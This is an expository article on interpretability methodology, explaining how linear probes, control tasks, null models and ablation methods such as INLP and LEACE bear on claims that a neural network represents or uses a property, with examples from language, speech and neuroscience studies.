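# Detecting a Signal in a Neural Network and Identifying the Representation It Uses

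## What it means to say that a model represents something

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. A typical finding is that the model represents X, where X might be the gender of a person described in a text, or whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Researchers often base this claim on a *probe*, a small and usually linear model trained to predict X from the network's internal numbers. If the probe predicts well, the information is present, but this doesn't show that the network uses it, or that the probe has found the network's own way of storing X rather than something correlated with X. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists "causal interpretations that outrun the evidence" among the field's recurring pitfalls.

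### Layers, activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, each layer computing an update and adding it on. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, write the rule as

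zⁱ⁺¹ = zⁱ + fⁱ(zⁱ)

where zⁱ is the vector on arrival at layer i and fⁱ is whatever that layer computes. (In a full transformer fⁱ also draws on the vectors at other token positions, which is how information moves along a text.) Because layers only add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of all the updates, and whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. An *activation* is, more generally, the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and token position for a given input.

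An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A *direction* is one axis in that space, usually not lined up with any single number in the list, and a *subspace* is a few axes taken together. To score an activation along a direction w, one multiplies the two number by number and sums the products; a linear probe does this and adds a constant. Much of the field assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, though nothing in the architecture guarantees it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis as h(x) ≈ Σ ρⱼ(x)wⱼ, meaning that the activation h is roughly a sum of fixed directions wⱼ, each scaled by how strongly the input x has the property ρⱼ.

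### Four claims

"The model represents X" can mean at least four things, in rough order of strength:

1. *Decodability.* A probe of a stated kind can recover X from the activations.
2. *Use.* Changing the information about X inside the network changes the output or a later computation.
3. *Role.* The signal does a particular job that the researcher has spelled out, such as carrying the verdict "this request is harmful" to the layers that choose between answering and refusing.
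4. *Identity.* The signal is the network's own encoding of X: complete, specific to X and used on ordinary inputs.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the lower part of this scale with refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher knows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold under a new kind of jailbreak.

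Philosophers have suggested criteria for getting from use to role. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three for an activation to represent a property: it correlates with the property, the model uses that information for its task, and it can misrepresent. By the third criterion, if the "harmful" value is put into the network while it processes a harmless prompt, the model should refuse, as it would if the prompt were harmful. Simply damaging the activations might also change the output, but there would be no particular reason to expect that change. The criteria go back to a 2023 paper by Harding, who tied them to a named task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this tie makes attributions of representation less general, and also drops misrepresentation from its list of criteria. The tie doesn't seem to be a problem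 for a claim about role, since a role is always a role in something.

The four claims are only roughly ordered. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer, six-step scale and warn that its steps are "evidential commitments rather than a universal chain of logical implications". Someone can recover a direction precisely without learning whether the network uses it. Researchers can also find activity that a system uses before they agree on what it represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of frogs, in which neuroscientists found the neural activity that supports prey detection but still debate exactly what that activity represents and in what format.

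### Encoding, decodability and use, defined

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a paper about auditing a benchmark of drone videos, offers compact definitions. Here, φ denotes the activations and M the property.

- φ *encodes* M if the mutual information I(φ; M) is above zero by some margin. Mutual information measures how much learning φ reduces uncertainty about M, on average, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. No probe enters the definition.
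- A family of probes *decodes* M if some probe R in the family has an expected error E[ℓ(R(φ), M)] below a stated tolerance ε, where ℓ is a measure of error.
- A network f *uses* M if P(f | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(f | do(M = m₂)) for some pair of values. The notation do(·), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means setting a variable by hand rather than waiting to observe it.

A network can encode information about a variable M even when no probe can predict M with lower mean squared error than a constant guess. Suppose M is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network stores only φ = M². Then φ determines the size of M but not its sign. Any probe's output is some function g(M²), which takes the same value for M and −M and is therefore uncorrelated with M. Its mean squared error is E[g²] + E[M²], which is at least 1, the error of a probe that ignores φ and always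 outputs 0.

The choice of probe family can matter just as much. Shi and colleagues store two independent features f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A probe that cuts off negative values, estimating f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0), is wrong only when both features are on. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. So a poor linear score does not mean that the feature is absent. Conversely, a very flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, so probing studies need controls for that.

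In Su and Zhang's definition of use, the experimenter sets M, the state of affairs in the world that the input describes. This shows whether the network's output depends on M by any route. To test one internal signal, the experimenter has to intervene inside the network by replacing the representation h with a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run, which Joshi and colleagues write as do(h := h̃). The two tests can give different results even in a very small network.

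### A network with a spare copy

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, a and b, which both equal x. The output y uses only a, so y = a.

A linear probe recovers x without error from b, from a, and from any mixture wₐ·a + w_b·b whose weights sum to 1. There are infinitely many such probes, so we cannot choose among them by accuracy. Setting b to zero leaves the output equal to x, but setting a to zero makes the output zero for every input. The network therefore does not use b, even though b encodes x and a linear probe can decode x from it. Setting x by hand changes y, so the network uses x in Su and Zhang's sense, but this does not show whether it uses a or b.

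Su and Zhang prove with a similar construction that decodability does not imply use. In their construction, the activations hold M and an unrelated variable Z, but the output depends only on the sign of Z. A researcher might suspect that the network ignores M after noticing that M does not predict the output. The spare copy is harder to catch because unit b correlates perfectly with both the input and the output, so only an intervention can show that the network does not use it.

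Trained networks can produce similar puzzles. Bhardwaj and colleagues probed π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, for *task progress*, the fraction of the task's time still remaining. A linear probe at the first layer explained 95% of the variance. Its reading barely changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction (an apple for a pear), so it was probably following the camera images alone. Retraining a probe at layer 10 with swapped instructions among its examples fixed this, but that probe explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary inputs. The researchers then pushed the first-layer activation along the original probe's direction to mimic a robot 20% further into its task. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. Bhardwaj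 and colleagues conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model does not use progress, because they pushed along only one direction at one layer. In the two-unit network, a push on b would fail in the same way even though a carries x to the output.

### What the identity claim requires

A claim that a signal is the network's representation of a variable must meet three conditions. The signal must be *complete*, meaning that nothing else in the network's state carries the variable. It must be *specific*, meaning that it carries nothing else. The network must use the signal on ordinary inputs, not only in states an experimenter has forced on it. The researcher must also state which changes of coordinates they treat as leaving the representation the same.

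Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure the first two conditions with probes. Given a subspace that supposedly holds a concept, they train one probe for the concept inside the subspace and another on what remains outside it. The first probe's accuracy is called *retention* and the second's is called *leakage*. A complete encoding has high retention and low leakage. To measure specificity, they train probes for a second concept in the same two places. The error inside the subspace is called *purity*, and the error outside is called *interference*. A specific encoding has high purity and low interference, since high interference means that removing the subspace also removed information about the second concept.

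They tried this on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. They found one gender subspace with logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the classes, and another with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept. The two subspaces differed, though each retained as much gender information as the whole activation. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a lot remained outside the logistic-regression one. Someone who ran only the usual probe would have missed that remaining information. Specificity can also fail in only one direction, since the gender subspaces held little information about profession, but the profession subspaces held some about gender.

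Making a subspace more complete can also make it less specific. Naowarat and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the speaker's identity in HuBERT, a speech model. As they enlarged it to as many as 700 dimensions, it captured more information about the speaker's identity, but also more about which speech sound the speaker was making. All these scores come from linear probes, so they are evidence about where information is located, not about what the network uses.

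The declaration about coordinates matters because it is not always clear whether two encodings are the same. If unit a stored −x or 2x and the output weight compensated, nobody would call that a different encoding, and Shi and colleagues accordingly count a direction as identified "up to permutation, sign, and scale". It is harder to say whether a rotation changes the encoding. If two features each have their own neuron and the space is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost and the two feature directions are still perpendicular. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), trained networks often match a simple algorithm only if the analyst first allows a change of coordinates of this kind.

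Allow rotations in the two-unit network, and the verdict on it flips. In the original coordinates unit a is specific and used but not complete, because b carries x too. Now describe the same network with the rotated axes u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. On every ordinary input v is zero and u equals √2·x, so u is the only axis that carries x. It carries nothing else, and setting it to zero sends the output to zero. By all three tests u is the encoding of x, even though half of it consists of a unit that the output never reads. To separate the two descriptions an experimenter must make a and b differ, which no ordinary input does. Joshi and colleagues have a general name for this predicament. Hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart form an *equivalence class*, and they want every interpretability claim to state its class. (Mathematicians have results on how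 small such a class can get, and under which assumptions.)

Some philosophers doubt that a network has a unique encoding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that carries the content, from the *content*, which is what that state is about. It questions whether networks have one true decomposition into vehicles. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a reason to doubt that we can speak of "the network's encoding" as if there were only one, but whether deleting b changes y does not depend on anyone's purposes.

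### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this question before machine learning researchers did. From the early 2000s, they trained linear classifiers on patterns of brain activity, mostly from fMRI scans, to predict what a volunteer was seeing. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) named the inference they usually drew the *decoder's dictum*, which holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. There is a reasonable argument for the dictum. If the brain stores information in a code, something in the brain must be able to read that code. A downstream neuron plausibly does so by forming a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so the brain can probably read whatever the classifier can.

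Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false because even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they find any combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it. Their best evidence comes from regions whose function was already well understood. Most cells in the visual area MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT, so ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would have put MT second despite its specialization for motion.

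A failure to decode can also mislead. In the macaque's anterior face patches, recordings from single neurons show a strong representation of face identity, but fMRI decoding could not find it. Decoding that also tracks behaviour is better evidence, but Ritchie and colleagues think it still falls short, because a region can carry information that reliably accompanies the information in use without being the source. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* has an example close to unit b. Signals about a movement could reach the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, before the movement starts, but they might be there only because the motor cortex sent a copy of its command.

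Some neuroscientists define representation partly by use. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), neural activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, keep three notions of representation: information, usable information, and information in actual use. Under the first notion, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. This notion is fine for some purposes and far too permissive for others.

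By contrast, *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines what an activation represents as whatever a given procedure can recover from it, regardless of what caused it. The definition is meant to cover illusions and dreams, where the content of brain activity has no matching stimulus. In the paper's experiments on image models, a picture could be reconstructed from activations that random noise had moved a long way. In lower and middle layers of the network VGG19, reconstructions stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original after noise had moved the activations by 0.7. The definition is consistent, and it amounts to treating the decodability claim as sufficient for representation. But the experiments suggest a reason to require more. If a huge region of activation space yields the same picture, recovering that picture is little evidence about which of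 those states the network's later layers could work with.

### Hu and colleagues' logic of inference

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and McGill University try to turn the neuroscientists' experience into a procedure for artificial networks. They propose five principles, P1 to P5, and a preliminary one, P0, which applies throughout. P0 is that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. For example, the measured effect of swapping activations between two runs varies with the metric and with how the experimenter corrupts the input.

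Researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as the neuron, as a hypothesis, because a method that looks for neurons will return neurons even though the computation may be organised at some other level. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective cells. Researchers should also distinguish information that is present in a system from information that enters its computation. In human vision, categories can be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

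P3 separates causal relevance from causal role, which is the step from the use claim to the role claim. The effect of deleting a component can fit several accounts of what the component does, partly because the rest of the system reacts to the deletion. To distinguish between these accounts, researchers state the supposed operation beforehand and derive from it where the effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same. P4 concerns how the roles depend on one another. P5 concerns what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. If that is not the object the study started with, the researcher returns to P1.

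This position paper reports no new experiments. Its P2 and P3 are the steps where the two-unit network and the refusal example go wrong, and Hu and colleagues say explicitly that a single study may take only some of the steps. They say less about identity. They mention redundancy under P4 as one way the parts of a mechanism might be arranged, but they don't ask researchers to rule it out before calling a signal the network's own encoding. P5 comes closer to addressing identity, since an encoding that changes with every training run is hard to describe as what the computation requires. But each of those runs could still contain a spare copy.

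## What can be read out of a model's activations

Decodability is the weakest of the four claims, but it still takes some work to establish, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, and what to compare it to.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

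A researcher picks a property and collects inputs labeled with it. They run the network on each input without changing its weights, and save the activation h at one layer. For a yes-or-no property, the usual linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. This is ordinary logistic regression. If there are several classes, each gets its own weights and the highest score wins.

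The researcher then scores the probe on examples it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. Testing on unseen examples matters because activations have many dimensions, and in d dimensions a linear probe can fit any labeling of up to d + 1 points, barring unlucky alignments. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 750 examples with 5,120 numbers each, so a probe could have fitted the training examples perfectly even if their labels had been random. The score is often accuracy, which researchers compare with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another common score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

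Even on unseen examples, a high probe score has at least four possible explanations. The network may have computed the property. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself, using the activations only as a copy of the input. The property may be so obvious in the input that a probe could also read it from an untrained network's activations. Or the probe may be reading another feature that correlates with the property in this dataset.

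### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, went after the second explanation. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, to tag each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and giving each occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the context. Nothing about English explains these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them word by word. Their measure is

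selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the probe with a hidden layer is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can also memorize nearly all of the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. The two probes also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the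 linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe found separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself. If so, the probe did part of the computation that a reader would have credited to ELMo.

Selectivity is flawed because the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. To memorize a tag for each word, the probe must identify the word from its activation, which is easier in some layers than in others. Hewitt and Liang use this to explain why layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. Word identity is probably easier to read from layer 1, and it strongly predicts part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that prompts the network instead of training a separate classifier on top. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, making it appear the least selective in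 the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that random labels do not guarantee that the control score comes from the probe alone.

High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but a probe that reads a correlated feature can be highly selective too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still overstates the evidence by presenting high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

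### Simple or powerful probes

The argument for simple probes starts from Hewitt and Liang's observation that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Its success then provides no evidence about the network. Belinkov reports an opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that one should use the most powerful probe available, because the researcher wants to know how much information about the property the activations hold, and a weak probe underestimates this. Hewitt and Liang's results give this argument some support. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the best hidden-layer probe reached 92.8% and the simpler, bilinear probe 91.0%, even after tuning both for selectivity.

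The problem with the second position is that a layer can never hold more information about a property than the input it was computed from. The text of a sentence determines most of its grammar, so with an ideal probe, every layer that loses none of this information would score the same as the raw text, and comparing layers would be pointless.

One compromise is to penalize a probe for its complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose imagining that the labels are sent to someone who already has the activations, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its errors. Random labels take many bits to send even when a large probe can learn them, so researchers can distinguish them from real labels without tuning the probe's size by hand. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that one can game a measure based only on accuracy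 or only on simplicity, and asks researchers to report the trade-off between the two.

The right probe seems to depend on the claim the researcher wants to make. A linear probe is a reasonable test of whether the next layer could easily use the property, but it is not enough to argue that a property is missing, as the example of two features stored in one number showed.

### Shuffled labels

Another control, which takes less work, keeps the activations and shuffles the labels among the examples. A probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance on unseen data, and if it doesn't, the procedure is leaking information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on small networks trained on formal tasks such as parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even). The shuffle moved whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserved any pattern tied to position. On parity, the control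 probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

The way labels are shuffled determines which alternative explanations a control can rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches activations from a model's written reasoning into another run, records whether each one recovers the correct answer, and tests whether a probe can predict this in advance. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. An ordinary shuffle would have broken that link too, so beating it would not have shown that the probes detected anything beyond position. All 50 of the main probes beat the same-position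 control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

### Untrained networks, and properties the task did not need

The last row of the table comes from a network whose upper layers had random weights, placed on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words before it considers context). A linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly. Random layers scramble the embeddings but mostly leave the words recoverable. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one therefore separates what training added from what was already in the input.

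A trained network can also retain information that its training task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. They then probed the encoders for tense on sentences where it varied. The probe scored 82.8% on one recurrent encoder, compared with 82.9% on an encoder of the same design trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

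Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the embeddings from random values instead, that encoder's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a version trained on the full dataset. That is still above chance, and in synthetic tests the encoders retained even properties that were distributed through the data as random noise. These were recurrent and bag-of-words models, not transformers, but the result showed that one can't infer from a good probe score that a network's task required the property.

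### Regressing out a confound

If a researcher suspects that a probe relies on a particular correlated feature, they can try to subtract that feature from the activations. They fit each number in the activation as a linear function of the feature, subtract the fitted part, and train the probe on what is left, called the *residual*. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests whether activations at the end of a prompt predict that the model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the paper removes length from every dimension of the activations. It also trains a probe on length alone as a baseline for the residual probe. The method removes only the linear trace of length, but the test is fair because many prompts of similar length have different outcomes.

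Sahoo and colleagues applied the same idea to a much worse confound. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 40 layers, represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation of some evidence) differently. As is common, they took 250 questions for each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark. At layer 32, a linear probe distinguished the three with 100% accuracy, and a test with 5,000 label shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

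A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark a question came from, inevitably also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical. One benchmark also offered two answer options, while the others offered four. After Sahoo and colleagues regressed out the benchmark, the number of options and the model's response length, accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

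But accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfectly good representation of deduction, because benchmark and reasoning type are the same variable here. Regressing out the benchmark therefore gives all three groups the same average activation (almost exactly, under the slightly damped regression that Sahoo and colleagues used). When the averages coincide, the logistic probe that best fits the training data ignores the activation. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave the milder test of removing only option count and length to future work.

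The study's other evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, by a rough similarity measure. Pushing activations from one type toward another corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random pushes, on at most 15 questions (p = 0.286). The study therefore shows that the original 100% result was not evidence for separate reasoning modes, but it doesn't rule them out, and regression on these 750 questions can't. Ruling them out would require questions that share one format but call for different kinds of reasoning.

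### The final answer or the next word

In other cases the confound is what the model is about to write. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Being able to read the final answer with a probe partway through does not by itself show that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that an activation just before a candidate's name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name, and a probe may be picking that up.

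To separate the two, they took synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and found the places where the model was about to name a *wrong* candidate and had not yet named the right one. They looked only at runs that ended in the correct answer. At each place they trained two probes of the same form, one for the candidate about to appear (M) and one for the final answer (F). Chance differs between them, because M is never the right answer, so with K candidates they compare

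gap = [accuracy(M) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − 1/K]

with the chance terms averaged over puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, over 353 runs, the probe named the next mention 96.6% of the time (chance 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (chance 18.6%), a gap of about 0.70. Llama-3.1-8B gave 86.7% and 24.0%. The final answer did become readable in the end: accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion, and reached 85.7% one token before.

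Han and colleagues tested whether the probe was too weak to detect the final answer by adding the correct candidate's embedding to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the Qwen probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it could detect a fairly faint signal of that form, though it might still have missed a signal stored in another form. In an exploratory test, they also replaced the layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The next candidate mentioned changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, against 0.3% with no intervention.

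This result does not hold in every setting. In the same paper, Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, with a probe that reads the whole chain of thought so far. This time the final answer was more readable than the next option mentioned. At layer 22, the probe beat a majority-letter guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next option. It beat the guess by 40 points for the final answer even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

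We don't know what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments. An attempt to vary model and task separately failed because some of the probes did not train. Even in the second setting, we can't determine from a readable final answer when the model became committed to it. Still, the remedy takes little work, since anyone who reports an answer probe can train a second one for the next mention at the same positions.

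### Reversing the direction of prediction

Ordinary probe scores have another weakness, which is that one can't compare them across properties. In wav2vec2, a speech model, linear probes identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. It doesn't follow that the speaker matters more to the model's activations, because the two tasks have different numbers of classes and different difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their *encoding probe* is a linear regression that predicts the activation from a list of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the acoustics, the word and its grammar. They score it by unexplained variance,

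UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. They then drop one feature, refit, and see how much UV rises. The rise is what that feature contributes beyond all the others, so the method also handles correlated features.

This measure reverses the ranking. In the basic wav2vec2 model, and in a version tuned to transcribe speech, speech sounds and acoustics each contribute more than speaker identity. In a version tuned to recognize speakers, the top layers encode almost nothing except the speaker, since UV rises close to 1 when that feature is removed. An ordinary probe can still decode speech sounds from those layers. The method also answers an old worry that probes for grammar only detect word identity. In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing the grammatical features raised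 UV even when the regression still had the words.

Shen and colleagues caution that a feature described by more numbers tends to look more important. When they reduced their word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. Comparing one feature across models is therefore safer than comparing different features within a model. They also caution that the share of variance doesn't measure use, because a later layer can put large weights on a direction that hardly varies.

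### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and at a 5% threshold about one in twenty tests will pass by chance when there is no real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

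The paper's remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, or *null model*. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and records a score T_obs, such as probe accuracy. They repeat the analysis on B randomized networks and compute

p = (1 + number of randomized networks scoring at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 randomized networks can be enough for a test at the conventional 0.05 level.

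The choice of null model matters more than the formula. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations have any relation to the property, and Sahoo and colleagues' confounded probe passed that test easily. Randomizing the weights tests whether training contributed anything. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This is a sensible test of claims about single neurons, but it would be useless against a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and perform just as well.

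The paper compared three well-known kinds of probing result with 100 randomized networks each. The first was sentiment in film reviews, read from BERT's activations averaged over each review. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks. The randomized networks can do this well because random embeddings still give each word its own vector. The average therefore reflects which words a review contains, and words like "dreadful" indicate its sentiment.

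In a test against a random network, part-of-speech tags were easier to read from BERT only in its middle layers, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing suggests. The other layers also contain the information, but the test gives no evidence that training made it easier to read there.

The third result concerned predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The paper kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. So the later layers add something to the model's linear map of the world, though much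 of it is already in the embeddings of the place names.

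## Removing the signal a probe reads

Researchers can test whether a network uses the signal a probe reads by removing that signal and checking whether the output changes, a method called *ablation*. The experiment is easy to run, but its result is hard to interpret, because deleting a direction from an activation can leave the property in the network or remove much more than the property.

### Projection and erasure

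Suppose a probe has weights w, scaled to length 1. The component of an activation x along w is (w·x)w, and ablation subtracts it:

x′ = x − (w·x)w

Every activation now has zero component along w, so this probe gives the same answer for every input. The formula for removing a k-dimensional subspace is x′ = x − UᵀUx, where the rows of the matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The rest of the network then runs on x′.

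After the direction one probe uses is projected out, another probe may still be able to recover the property. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where z is the property (1 or −1, equally often) and n is independent noise with average zero. A probe that computes h₁ − h₂ recovers z exactly. Projecting out its direction replaces both numbers with their average, n + z/2. If the noise is small, a new probe can easily recover z from this average.

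*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) addresses this by repeating the projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier, projects out its directions, and trains a new classifier on what is left, continuing until the classifier is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round also deletes n + z/2, which removes n along with z.

*LEACE* (2023) presents a gentler method, least-squares concept erasure, based on a theorem. No linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, exactly when every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have on the class's average activation. If all classes share one average, the probe can therefore do no better than giving every input the same answer. (This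 is why Sahoo and colleagues' regression could not have found a reasoning signal.) LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalizes the averages:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which rescales them to vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes this. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels. In the example, LEACE estimates z as h₁ − h₂ and subtracts it from h₁ alone, leaving (n, n), which removes the property and keeps the noise intact. This works because LEACE can measure the signal along one direction and subtract it along another. Earlier methods could not, because they used only perpendicular projections.

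*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates. The paper also warns that a linear score can still be useful under AUROC, which measures ranking, even when both classes have the same average. For example, if one class scores 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, while the other always scores 0, both average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. Nonlinear signals can also survive LEACE.

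### Completeness and selectivity

A removal should be *complete*, removing all of the target property, and *selective*, leaving everything else unchanged. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) credit Canby and colleagues (2025) with emphasizing both requirements. A researcher can check both by training new probes after the removal, much as Naowarat and colleagues trained probes on what lay outside a subspace.

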